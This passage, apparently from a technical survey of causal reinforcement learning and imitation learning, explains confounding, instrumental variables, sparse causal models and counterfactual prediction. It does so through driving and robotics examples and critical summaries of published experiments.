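Covering the dashboard works because the image still contains everything the driver reacted to. If the driver brakes after hearing another driver's horn and the car has no microphone, the imitator has too little information instead of too much. The horn is a hidden confounder if whatever made the other driver honk also affects the risk of a crash.

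Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) studied when an imitator can still match the expert exactly. For a single decision, it is enough that the imitator observes a set of variables Z that meets the conditions for back-door adjustment. The imitator can then copy how often the expert chose each action for each value of Z, and its outcomes will have the same distribution as the expert's:

Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | do(a), z) = Σ P(z) P(a | z) P(y | a, z) = P(y)

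The sums run over z and a. The left side describes the imitator's outcomes, and the back-door conditions let us replace do(a) with a. The demonstrations don't need to record the outcome y.

The following graph passes the test. A driver hears rain on the roof and sees the wet road, while the imitator sees only the road:

- rain → road surface → crash
- rain → braking
- road surface → braking → crash

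Two paths between braking and crash have an arrow into braking. One goes from braking back to the road surface and then to crash. The other goes from braking back to rain, then through the road surface to crash. Conditioning on the road surface blocks both paths, so the imitator doesn't need to hear the rain.

The graph fails if the imitator can't see the road surface, because nothing it observes then blocks the path braking ← road surface → crash. In the earlier braking log, the human drivers braked hard in 34% of all cases, mostly on wet roads, and crashed 10.1% of the time. An imitator that braked hard equally often but at random would crash 0.34 × 6.7% + 0.66 × 18.5% = 14.5% of the time. Braking hard 71% of the time would match the humans' crash rate, and always braking hard would beat it, but neither result can be calculated from demonstrations that don't record the road surface or the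 crashes.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, point out that this work makes the strong assumption that the imitator already has the causal graph. The condition is most useful for checking whether the car's sensors measure enough. A developer can draw the graph, find an open path and work out what the car would have to measure to block it.

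A history of observations can sometimes stand in for the missing sensor, since the car's response to braking gives a clue to the road surface. However, past actions in the history can mislead the imitator in the same way as the dashboard light. An expert's hard braking is evidence that the expert saw water, but a network trained only on the expert's histories will wrongly treat its own hard braking as evidence of water too, and may keep braking. Ortega and colleagues (2021) call such errors delusions. To avoid them, the imitator should update its beliefs about the road from how the car responds to an action, not from having chosen that action.

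### Noise that lasts from one step to the next

The recorded action can also contain noise that the expert didn't intend. Noise that is independent at each step averages out in a large dataset, but noise that persists across steps does not.

Suppose a driver tries to keep a car in the centre of its lane in gusty wind. Let sₜ be the car's distance to the right of the centre and aₜ its recorded sideways movement in one time step. The driver aims to remove half of the offset at each step, and every gust pushes the car for two steps:

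aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

The gusts u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a long recording, ordinary regression of aₜ on sₜ gives a slope of −0.25, so the imitator learns to correct only a quarter of the offset. A car to the right of the centre has often just been pushed there by a gust that is still blowing, which makes the driver's correction look weaker than it was. In the same wind, the variance of the imitator's position would be 8, compared with 4 for the driver.

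Using the position two steps earlier, sₜ₋₂, as an instrument can recover the correct slope. This position helps to predict the current position, is unrelated to the current gusts, and affects the driver's correction only through the current position. Its covariance is −0.75 with the current action and 1.5 with the current position. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.5, the driver's actual rule. Swamy and colleagues (2022) introduced this use of earlier history for imitation under temporally correlated noise.

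The instrument must come from before the noise began, but older positions are less correlated with the current one. In this example, the correlation is 0.375 for the position two steps earlier and about 0.0015 for the position ten steps earlier. If the gusts lasted ten steps, the instrument would be so weak that an analyst would need an enormous recording to get a useful estimate.

### Handling both kinds of hidden influence

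Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, address both problems together. One of their examples is an airline whose staff set prices using seasonal demand, which the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff at the time, also affect both the recorded prices and the profits. In general, the recorded action is

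aₜ = π_E(sₜ, cₜ) + eₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, cₜ is context that only the expert sees, and eₜ is noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the action and that noise k steps apart is independent.

The imitator can't copy π_E directly without cₜ, so it learns a policy π that estimates the expert's intended action from the whole history hₜ. Ordinary cloning on histories would absorb the noise as well. The algorithm, DML-IL, therefore uses the history up to k steps ago as an instrument and looks for a policy that satisfies

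E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

DML-IL first trains a model to generate possible histories for the k steps after hₜ₋ₖ, then trains the policy on them. The condition compares averages, so the training has to average the policy's responses before measuring the error. The loss printed in the paper instead compares one generated action with the response to one generated history. If this is read literally, with both from the same draw, it would amount to ordinary regression, which gave −0.25 in the wind example. The experimental results suggest that the paper's code avoids this, but anyone who reimplements the method should check that their code does too.

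The experiments used a simulation of ticket pricing and three simulated robots: Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper. The robots had to move at a changing target speed that the expert knew but the data omitted. Each imitator learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. Each comparison method lacks at least one of DML-IL's two parts. Cloning from the current state has neither, cloning from histories addresses only the missing context, and ResiduIL uses only the instrument. DML-IL earned the highest rewards in all four environments, and ResiduIL generally came second. Both forms of cloning did little better than random behaviour in ticket pricing. These results are good evidence that the instrument contributed to the gain, at least under noise that fits the assumptions.

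The evidence about the hidden context is weaker. In the robot tasks, Shao and colleagues divided each recorded change in position by the target speed so that the imitator could infer the speed from the history. Real demonstrations may not contain information that reveals the hidden context.

The user must also supply k, and the data generally can't confirm it. If k is too small, the noise biases the result again, and if it is too large, the instrument is weaker. The table shows average rewards when the true k was 10, scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is an expert without noise.

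| Value of k given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Shao and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected reward that the imitator loses relative to the expert over T steps:

T² (cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the remaining error in the condition above, ν is larger for weaker instruments, c depends on the noise, and δ measures how much of the context cannot be inferred from the history. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than T, so for the 500-step episodes in the experiments, the bound is informative only if the expression in brackets is below 0.002.

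It is plausible to model wind acting on a drone as additive noise, but Shao and colleagues warn that this assumption often isn't plausible in healthcare, where hidden influences tend to combine with treatment in more complicated ways.

### Removing misleading features in practice

If the observations contain everything the expert used, the remaining problem is the simpler one of removing misleading inputs such as the dashboard light. Pfrommer and colleagues do this without rewards or further questions to the expert. They only need to control how each demonstration starts.

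At the first step there are no earlier actions to create misleading correlations. The developer sets the starting state at random, for example by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, and then the expert takes over. The algorithm keeps a feature if at least one starting variable is statistically related both to that feature in the first frame and to one of the expert's next few actions. It keeps the pedestrian's image because the pedestrian's starting position affects both the image and the expert's braking. It removes the dashboard light because the light in the first frame is unrelated to anything the developer varied.

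Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost never removes a feature that the expert uses. It may keep features that the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a pedestrian's shadow, because the shadow depends on the same starting position as the pedestrian. The guarantee also requires random starts that cover every possible state, including one with a pedestrian just in front of a fast car, so this method, too, is better suited to a simulator when used for driving.

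In tests on balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm, a coloured square or a moving dot in the image showed the expert's previous action. The algorithm's policy clearly outperformed ordinary cloning in both tasks. With the pole, it performed almost as well as a policy for which a person had covered the signal. With the arm, a gap remained, probably because the learned features mixed the dot with other parts of the image.

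A human teacher can instead point out what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher attaches small printed markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud while guiding a robot arm. Software finds the marked or mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. One network learns to predict the marker positions and the teacher's actions from these masked images. A second network learns to extract the first network's features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or instructions after training.

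Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on four tasks with a real robot arm. They placed misleading objects in the demonstrations, such as a yellow cup that always stood behind the red button the robot had to press, and then broke these patterns in the tests. With 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than a method that also received spoken instructions and one that focused on the relevant objects. The object-focused method succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because its object detector often failed while the robot was moving, whereas CIVIL uses its detector only in training.

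In a separate study, ten people taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or 9 with markers and speech. With equal teaching time, CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and behavioural cloning in about 40%.

A reduction in causal confusion explains only part of this gain, and it is hard to tell how much. Cloning failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests and CIVIL in 15%, a gap almost as large as the difference in overall success. The cup always started in the same place, so the markers probably helped by teaching the robot to grasp more precisely. In some of the simulations, CIVIL also received extra images labelled with object positions. A fairer test of the causal explanation would give cloning the same position labels and leave the background visible.

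CIVIL relies on the teacher to identify causes, so its features are only as good as the teacher's account. If the teacher forgets to mention an object that influenced their actions, the software blacks it out. Pfrommer and colleagues' algorithm is more cautious about excluding possible causes, but it requires control over the starting state. De Haan and colleagues' search requires neither a teacher's explanation nor controlled starts, but either the robot has to act with policies that may be wrong or the expert has to answer questions.

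More varied demonstrations can remove some correlations without a special algorithm. Dai and colleagues give the example of a cup that always stands beside a bowl. "Reach for the cup" and "reach for the spot beside the bowl" then fit every demonstration equally well, however many there are. Moving the bowl away from the cup in a few demonstrations makes it possible to tell the two rules apart.

Recording demonstrations in more towns and kinds of weather doesn't help with the dashboard light, because the light comes on with the brake in all of them. The developer has to break that link, for example by disconnecting the light or switching it on at random during the demonstrations. But they would first have to suspect the light, and the policy's score on held-out drives gives them no reason to suspect it.

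## Using the graph in planning and policy optimisation

An imitation learner uses a causal graph only to choose its inputs. A learner that also receives rewards can build the graph into its planning model, policy update rule and exploration strategy.

### Predicting each variable from its causes

A transition model can use the graph by predicting each variable from its direct causes alone:

P(s' | s, a) = P(s'₁ | causes of s'₁) × P(s'₂ | causes of s'₂) × …

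Suppose the state has ten binary variables and the action is also binary, which gives 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048 combinations of state and action. A dense model needs a probability for each of the ten variables in each combination, or 20,480 in total. If each variable has only three direct causes, a model that uses the graph needs 2³ = 8 probabilities per variable, or 80 in total.

The sparse model also needs less data. If 20,480 recorded steps cover all the combinations evenly, the dense model has ten cases for estimating each probability and the sparse one has 2,560. For a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 in the dense model and 0.01 in the sparse one. The sparse model can also make predictions for a combination that never occurred, provided the data include the relevant settings of each variable's three causes.

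An unnecessary arrow doubles the number of probabilities for one variable, so the model needs more data, but it causes no bias. A missing arrow is worse because the model averages over the cause it leaves out. That average is correct only for the mix of conditions in the training data, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### A dense model that fits the data and fails later

Suppose a car at a certain speed needs 30 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. In the training data, the wipers are on whenever the road is wet and off whenever it is dry. A dense linear model predicts the stopping distance from both:

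distance = 30 + b₁ × wet + b₂ × wipers

Any b₁ and b₂ that add up to 20 fit the data perfectly. If gradient descent starts with both at zero, they receive identical updates and both end up at 10. A sparse model that uses only the road surface has b₁ = 20. Neither model makes errors on the training data or on held-out data from the same drives.

Then the rain stops and the driver switches off the wipers while the road is still wet. The sparse model correctly predicts that the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the dense model predicts 40. If the car's software relies on the dense model and starts to brake 45 metres from an obstacle, the car will hit it. A graph with the wrong arrow would cause an even larger error. If it kept the wipers and left out the road surface, the model would predict 30 metres.

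The training data can't show which graph is right, because the two variables always agree, and another 10,000 ordinary drives wouldn't help. An engineer has to supply that knowledge or collect cases in which the variables disagree. With noise-free measurements, one such case would be enough to correct the dense model. If noise in the measured distances has a standard deviation of 5 metres, the standard error of b₂ is about 5/√m metres with m such cases, or 2.5 metres with four cases and 0.5 metres with 100.

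With enough varied data, the dense model therefore predicts as well as the sparse one. The amount of data needed depends on the type of model. A linear model has only one coefficient to correct for each misleading input, while a table for the ten binary variables needs data from all 2,048 combinations.

### Planning and practising with a causal model

Causal model-based policy optimisation (C-MBPO) trains a policy on experience from a sparse model. Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, start with an agent that acts at random, and use the resulting data to find the direct causes of each state variable and of the reward. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

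1. **Fit the equations.** For each state variable and the reward, train several neural networks that take only its direct causes as inputs and predict a probability distribution.
2. **Act.** Take an action in the real environment and record the result.
3. **Simulate.** Start from recorded states, let the current policy choose actions, and use the networks to generate the next few steps.
4. **Update the policy.** Apply soft actor-critic (SAC) to the simulated steps. Early in training, mix in real ones.

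Caron and colleagues call the simulated steps counterfactual, but in Pearl's terms they are interventional, because the networks draw new noise for each step instead of recovering the noise from the recorded case.

The test environment resembles a lever that moves a door, with a light that indicates the door's position. The reward depends only on the door:

X' = f(X, A) + noise

Z' = X' + noise

R = 0.1 − 0.1X² + noise

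X is the position of the door, Z is the light and A is the action. Over an episode of 200 steps, the highest possible average total is 20. Caron and colleagues compared C-MBPO with plain SAC and with MBPO, which also trains its policy in a learned model, but a dense one. With the light working normally, C-MBPO scored 19.06, MBPO 18.64 and SAC 18.61.

When the light was stuck at zero, C-MBPO still scored 19.05, but SAC fell to 17.64 and MBPO to 16.96. Zero is also the reading for the best door position, so a policy that relies on the light is less likely to correct the door. When the light showed the opposite of the door's position, SAC scored 9.61 and MBPO only 1.30. MBPO probably did worse than SAC because its reward model had learned the false link between light and reward, and the policy was then trained on simulated experience containing the same link.

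This is evidence of robustness, but the environment has only two state variables and the shifts break exactly the link the graph rules out. The error ranges describe variation between test episodes, so they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. It is also unclear why the C-MBPO policy ignores the light, because an accurate simulator would reproduce the correlation between the light and the door, and a policy trained on its output could still rely on the light. The published algorithm has no step that removes the light from the policy's inputs, and a reimplementation should include one.

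A planner can also use the separate equations to prepare for a change that it hasn't identified. Suppose a car's brake pads are worn with probability p. Hard braking has a reward of −1 because of the jolt, whether or not the pads are worn. Soft braking has a reward of 0 with good pads and −10 with worn ones. The expected values are −1 for hard braking and −10p for soft braking, so soft braking is better only if p is below 0.1. On a plot of value against p, each plan is a straight line, and the best achievable value at each p is on the higher line.

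Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best value remains piecewise linear and convex over any finite number of steps if the planner tracks the joint probability of each state and each possible shift. Existing planning methods for POMDPs rely on the same property, so they can be adapted to unknown shifts. Planning can still require a lot of computation, because the number of linear pieces can grow very quickly with the number of steps.

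### Dropping variables the task doesn't need

The graph also shows which inputs to remove from a policy. Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) chooses them without considering the reward, so driving software would discard the traffic lights, which the car can't change. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* gives this example to motivate a different rule, causal bisimulation modelling (CBM), which starts from the reward:

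1. Find the state variables that affect the reward, with the same kind of test that CDL uses for state transitions.
2. Follow the arrows backwards from these variables, and also keep their causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.
3. Train the policy on the variables that remain.

If the learned graph is correct and the recorded variables make up the whole state, the best policy on the smaller state obtains as much reward as the best policy on the full one. With ten binary variables, keeping four reduces the number of states from 1,024 to 16. The equations for the state variables don't depend on the reward, so the developer can reuse them for another task and repeat only the steps that involve the reward.

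In simulated robot manipulation and in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks, CBM learned almost as quickly as a learner that was given the correct variables in advance. This is mainly evidence of faster learning. On robustness, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that the CausalPPO algorithm removed 99.8–100% of the performance gap caused by misleading features in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. However, CausalPPO is designed not to receive those features as input, so they can't mislead it. The harder problem is identifying which inputs are misleading.

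If a missing arrow leads the developer to drop a necessary variable, policy training can't make up for the loss. Dropping variables that aren't causes can also do harm when the state is incomplete. The wipers don't affect the stopping distance, but in a car with no sensor for water they may be the best available evidence of a wet road. Dropping the wiper variable makes sense only if the car records the road surface in some other way.

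If the policy must also respect a safety limit, the developer should trace the arrows back from the harm as well as from the reward. Otherwise CBM may drop variables that predict only the harm.

### Crediting each action with its own effects

A robot that moves its arm while driving chooses several numbers at each step, such as its base speed and joint angles. Its reward is often a sum of separate terms, such as one for reaching the goal and one for avoiding collisions. Policy gradient methods adjust the probability of each action according to its advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy's average from the same state. Normally, each part of the action gets credit for the whole sum.

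Suppose the base moves towards the goal, with an advantage of +1, while the arm hits a shelf, with an advantage of −5. The total is −4, so the update discourages both movements, including the good one. Over many steps such errors average out, but they make learning slow and erratic.

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2023), in *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation*, give each part of the action credit only for the terms it affects. Let Bᵢⱼ be 1 if action part i affects reward term j and 0 otherwise, and let Advⱼ be the advantage on term j. The ordinary and causal gradients are averages of

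Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | s) × Σⱼ Advⱼ

Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | s) × Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ Advⱼ

In the example, the base now gets +1 and the arm −5. If B is correct, the two gradients have the same average. The probabilities of the possible values of aᵢ always sum to 1, so ∇ log π(aᵢ | s) averages to zero, and multiplying it by something that aᵢ doesn't affect adds only noise. If a reward has eight terms that vary independently and equally, the signal for an action part that affects two of them has a quarter of the full reward's variance.

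The method, Causal MoMa, first has the robot act at random and tests which parts of the action help to predict each reward term over the next few steps. It then trains the policy with a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. The test can miss effects that take longer to appear. For example, if driving to the wrong side of a table makes a cup unreachable a minute later, B may have a zero where it should have a one, and the base will never learn from that failure. For this reason, Hu and colleagues list long tasks with rare rewards as a limitation.

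Their experiments compare different versions of the matrix B, which makes it easier to judge how much the causal information contributed. In a simple grid world with five reward terms, the learned matrix was exactly right. Plain PPO learned to avoid every tile that required an arm movement, so it never reached the goal. A hand-written matrix with some unnecessary arrows worked almost as well as the learned one, while a random matrix did worse than plain PPO.

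In a more realistic household simulation, two types of robot had to reach a point without collisions. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each robot and method:

| Method | HSR robot | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal MoMa | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| PPO with separate credit for arm and base | 76.1% | 78.7% |
| Plain PPO | 74.3% | 79.0% |

The simple division into arm and base made little difference here, so most of the gain came from the more detailed matrix.

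Hu and colleagues then ran the HSR policy on a real robot in a mock apartment that hadn't appeared in training. The robot came within 15 centimetres of the goal without a collision in 50 of 54 runs, which included fixed and moving goals and obstacles. A conventional motion planner that recalculated its path every three seconds succeeded in 23 runs, even though it had a map of the apartment. Most of its failures involved moving goals or obstacles, which travelled about 90 centimetres between plans. The planner did slightly better when the goal and obstacles were fixed, succeeding in eight of nine runs compared with the learned policy's seven, because the policy had trouble getting around a sofa bed.

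The hardware tests show that the policy can work outside the simulator, but they don't show that causal credit was the reason, because they didn't include plain PPO for comparison. The evidence that causal credit improves learning comes from simulation. Success required avoiding collisions, so the gains are relevant to safety, but the method sets no limit on how often collisions may happen.

### Exploring where actions matter

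SAC's reward for varied actions treats every part of the action alike. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, give each part a weight Bᵢ according to its estimated effect on the reward, and change the target for the expected return Q(s, a) to

r + γ[Q(s', a') + α Σᵢ Bᵢ H(aᵢ | s')]

H(aᵢ | s') is the entropy of action part i, a measure of how much it varies. If the weights for gripping and sideways movement are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent gets nine times as much reward for varying its grip as for varying its sideways movement by the same amount. ACE recalculates the weights at regular intervals from recent experience. When a simulated arm learned to hammer in a screw, the weights first favoured lowering the arm and gripping, then moving towards the screw, and then gripping and vertical movement again.

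Ji and colleagues tested ACE on 29 simulated control tasks and report that performance improved by a factor of 2.1 on difficult manipulation tasks, 1.1 on walking and similar movement, 2.2 on tasks with a robotic hand, and 3.7 on tasks with rare rewards. This is evidence of faster learning, but the causal weights may not explain all of it, because ACE also partly resets its neural networks when many of their units have almost stopped learning, and the factors are for the whole algorithm. Shuffling the weights among the action parts while keeping the resets would show how much the causal estimates contribute.

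The weights measure effects on the immediate reward, so they can be a poor guide to which actions to explore. Opening a gripper, for example, may bring no reward until the robot picks something up several steps later. If that action's weight is close to zero, the agent has little incentive to try it and may never discover its value. ACE also encourages the most randomness in the actions with the largest effects, which could make a car steer randomly on a real road.

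*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also weights actions by their effect on the reward. It adds a second bonus for actions that vary but can be inferred from the next state, which steers the agent towards actions with distinct results.

Yu and colleagues use influence to choose places worth reaching. They define the causal capacity of a state as the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random:

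C(s) = H(S' | S = s)

The capacity is low in a corridor, where most actions lead to much the same place, and higher at a junction. The algorithm collects random experience, estimates C(s) by grouping similar next states, and uses the states with the highest values as subgoals. A separate network learns to choose the agent's next subgoal, and the agent receives extra reward for approaching it.

In simulated mazes and houses, combining this method with TD3, a standard algorithm, gave a success rate at least 25% higher on average than those of the other algorithms tested. Training took 5.1 hours, compared with 2.3 for TD3 alone. The other algorithms didn't receive the extra reward for approaching subgoals, so part of the gain may come from more frequent feedback. A test with evenly spaced subgoals would help separate the effect of that feedback from the effect of choosing junctions as subgoals.

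Causal capacity is also only an upper limit on the agent's influence. It is 2 bits at a junction where the agent can choose any of four exits. It is also 2 bits in a room where the agent has no influence because a revolving floor sends it to one of four exits at random. The measure by Seitzer and colleagues, which compares the results of different actions, would give 2 bits for the junction and zero for the revolving floor. The two measures nearly agree in a maze where movement is predictable, but in traffic, causal capacity would also be high wherever other drivers behave unpredictably.

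### Training against broken correlations

In many places, traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness and traffic don't cause each other, because both follow the daily pattern of human activity, but driving software may learn to expect an empty road whenever it is dark. It may then fail on the night of a concert. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, describe such problems as state-confounded Markov decision processes. At each step, a hidden variable c helps to determine several parts of the next state:

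s'ᵢ is drawn from Pᵢ(s'ᵢ | s, a, c)

Unlike the hidden confounders in logged data, c doesn't influence the action directly. The policy can therefore perform poorly under a different distribution of c even if the effects of actions were estimated correctly in training.

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all transition models within a set distance of the original. At a distance of 0.1, for example, a model can move up to 10% of the probability to the worst possible next state, which could be heavy traffic at night but also a lorry that appears from nowhere. A small distance gives too little protection against the concert, while a large one makes the policy too cautious to be useful. Ding and colleagues instead take the worst case over distributions of c, so brightness and traffic change only in ways that some value of c could produce.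 They construct problems with rewards between 0 and 1 in which, for large shifts in c, ordinary robust training loses at least T/8 over T steps, whatever distance it uses.

Their practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, doesn't calculate this worst case, because neither c nor its distribution is known. It creates unusual states by swapping values between recorded ones:

1. Select a share of the recorded steps, and for each one pick a state variable i at random.
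2. Among the other steps in the batch, find the one with the highest ratio of (difference in variable i)² to (difference in all other variables)². Copy its value of i.
3. Use a sparse causal model to predict the next state and reward for the altered state and the recorded action.
4. Train the policy with SAC on a mixture of original and altered steps.

Suppose a recorded state has brightness 1.0 and traffic 0.8, and the algorithm picks brightness. One candidate, with brightness 0.0 and traffic 0.6, scores 1/0.04 = 25. Another, with brightness 0.1 and traffic 0.2, scores 0.81/0.36 = 2.25. The algorithm copies the first candidate's brightness, which gives a dark road with heavy traffic.

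Ding and colleagues designed eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks in which a correlation present in training changes in testing. The table shows rewards after the change, scaled so that SAC's reward before the change is 1. The noise-trained version is one of their ordinary robust baselines, which adds normally distributed noise to the states.

| Task | SAC | SAC trained with noise | RSC-SAC |
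|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC lost little in the original conditions, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06. These results are strong evidence that it is robust to the kind of shift it targets, but its advantage didn't extend to all disturbances. With a small amount of random noise in the Lift task, RSC-SAC scored 0.94 and SAC 0.77, but with ten times as much noise, RSC-SAC scored 0.44 and SAC 0.46. The results measure reward, so they don't show how often the driving policies crashed.

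Both the swaps and the graph contributed. In the Behavior task, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swaps and to 0.51 without the graph. A dense model may have learned that darkness goes with light traffic, and its predictions for the altered states would then bring back the correlation that the swap removed. Simply penalising SAC for using many inputs helped when the misleading variable was irrelevant to the task, but not when both correlated variables mattered, because the policy then needs both and has to learn how to act on new combinations.

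A missing arrow in the model would give the altered states wrong rewards or outcomes, and the policy would learn from them as if they were real. The swaps can also separate variables that belong together, such as a car's speed and the rotation of its wheels. The graph doesn't prevent this, because its arrows run only from one time step to the next. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such swaps can reduce performance. When altered steps made up more than 80% of the training data, RSC-SAC did much worse before and after the shift.

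The comparison also left out the simple alternative of training SAC in a simulator that varies brightness and traffic independently. Swapping could be more useful with recordings from real roads, where researchers can't control these conditions, but Ding and colleagues tested it only in simulation and on states described by a few variables.

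## Learning from counterfactual outcomes

RSC-SAC alters recorded states, but its model then predicts what happens next without using the recorded outcome. A counterfactual method uses that outcome to infer the chance events behind it, and assumes the same events would have occurred under a different action. One recorded step can then indicate how several untried actions would have turned out, and whether a bad result came from a bad decision or bad luck.

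### Inferring the noise and changing the action

The calculation has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. **Infer the noise.** Use the recorded state, action and outcome to find the noise terms, or a probability distribution over them.
2. **Change the action.** Replace the equation for the action with the alternative.
3. **Predict again.** Solve the other equations with the same noise.

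In HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, Randall Balestriero, who helped develop a recent method of this kind, gives the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. Suppose the boat's model predicts that it will land 10 metres downstream if it steers left and 16 metres if it steers right. The boat steers left and lands 12 metres downstream. The current added two metres on this crossing, so the counterfactual landing point for steering right is 16 + 2 = 18 metres downstream.

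Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun (2026), in *Counterfactual World Models*, write the rule as

outcome under a' = recorded outcome + μ(s, a') − μ(s, a)

where μ is the model's average prediction for each action. For the boat, this is 12 + 16 − 10 = 18.

A model that skips the first step would predict 16 metres, the average over all possible currents. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) criticises current video-generating driving models for skipping the same step. They receive the alternative action and the history before it, but not what followed in the recorded drive, so they generate a plausible future rather than the counterfactual for that drive.

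### When the two metres carry over

The rule is exact if the outcome is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the action and one that depends on the disturbance ε:

Y = m(s, a) + q(s, ε)

A current of uniform strength fits this equation because it carries the boat equally far whichever way the boat steers. Applying the rule requires identifying only the current's contribution to the outcome, not the current. Balestriero and colleagues prove that no other rule is exact in every world of this form.

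Real currents vary from place to place, so steering right takes the boat into a slightly different current. Over a short time step h, the effects of the steering and the current each grow in proportion to h. Their interaction grows only with h², since the steering must move the boat before the current can act on it differently. The share of the disturbance's variance that the rule gets wrong therefore shrinks in proportion to h². How short the step must be depends on the system, and we can't determine it from ordinary recordings.

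The rule fails when the disturbance scales the action's effect instead of adding to it, as a slippery road does. Suppose a car's model predicts that it will stop in 50 metres with soft braking and 25 metres with hard braking, but the grip is half its usual level, which doubles both distances. The car brakes softly and needs 100 metres, 50 more than predicted. The rule adds these 50 metres to the prediction for hard braking and gives 75 metres, but the car would have stopped in 50. If an obstacle was 60 metres away, someone using the rule would attribute the collision to bad luck, even though hard braking would have prevented it.

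A worn motor that delivers only a fraction of the commanded power causes the same error. HeadTopics lists a weak motor among the surprises the method can handle, but in the preprint it is a standard failure case. The rule can also fail if an object hits something during the time step or if a control reaches its limit.

Balestriero and colleagues measure the problem by ρ, the variance of the action's effect across disturbances divided by the variance of the outcome under the alternative action. If ρ is above 1, the correction does more harm than good, even with a perfect model. Recordings can reveal some bad cases. In the braking example, stopping distances vary twice as much under soft braking as under hard braking, which would be impossible if the disturbance added the same distance to both. But equal variation doesn't prove the rule is safe.

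The log must also be free of hidden confounding, which it is not if a skipper feels the current and steers against it.

### Tests on simulated robots

Balestriero and colleagues tested the rule on images from simulators. Existing image networks turned each image into features, and a small additional network predicted the next features from recorded steps. The correction needed no further training.

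On four tasks, which involved a robot hand, a ball and cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid, the uncorrected predictions explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, the same networks explained 86–96%. A predictor that knew the simulator exactly but not the disturbance explained about 50%. When the researchers shuffled the recorded outcomes between events, the variance explained fell to 6% or less, so the gain came from the information in each recorded outcome and not from a better network.

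The main results come from disturbances that suit the correction rule, such as a constant offset in a motor's target. When the disturbance scaled the commands to the robot hand, the corrected predictions explained at most 11% of the variance, while the uncorrected ones explained 41–42%. In a task where a pusher might or might not touch a block, the correction made predictions of the block's velocity worse, even when it used exact averages from the simulator.

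The results also depend on which variables are corrected. Adding and subtracting raw images of the boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy. Correcting physical quantities, such as positions, worked best, but it required training another network on labelled images to read those quantities from the features. Correcting the features directly needs no labels, and it explained 73–94% of the variance on the four tasks.

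A final test used the predictions to choose actions. After one step, a planner searched for the action that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for the uncorrected model and 14–23% for a planner with access to the simulator but not the recorded outcome. However, the test replayed the same event, which a robot can't do with a real gust of wind, so the method helps the robot's next attempt only to the extent that the disturbance persists. When a fault lasted for a whole episode, the success rate over three further steps rose from 4–25% to 11–51%.

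### Why experiments cannot settle a counterfactual

A driver can take either of two routes, A = 0 or A = 1, and arrives late (Y = 1) or on time (Y = 0). Let U be a fair coin flip, made afresh each day. Here are two possible models:

- **Storm:** Y = U. Half the time, a storm delays traffic on both routes.
- **Roadworks:** Y = U xor A, which is 1 if U and A differ. Every day, roadworks delay one route and leave the other clear.

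In both models, the driver is late half the time on each route, whether they choose the route or somebody else assigns it, so no experiment that tries one route a day can distinguish the models. However, if the driver took route 0 and was late, U was 1. Had they taken route 1 that day, they would still have been late in the storm model but on time in the roadworks model.

A larger neural network doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a network generates outcomes from random noise, and we reverse the sign of the noise for one action only. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the network still generates each outcome equally often, so it fits the data as well as before. But noise inferred from an outcome under one action now predicts a different outcome under the other. For this reason, Schulte and Poupart hold that questions about what would have happened need a causal model, even in online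 learning.

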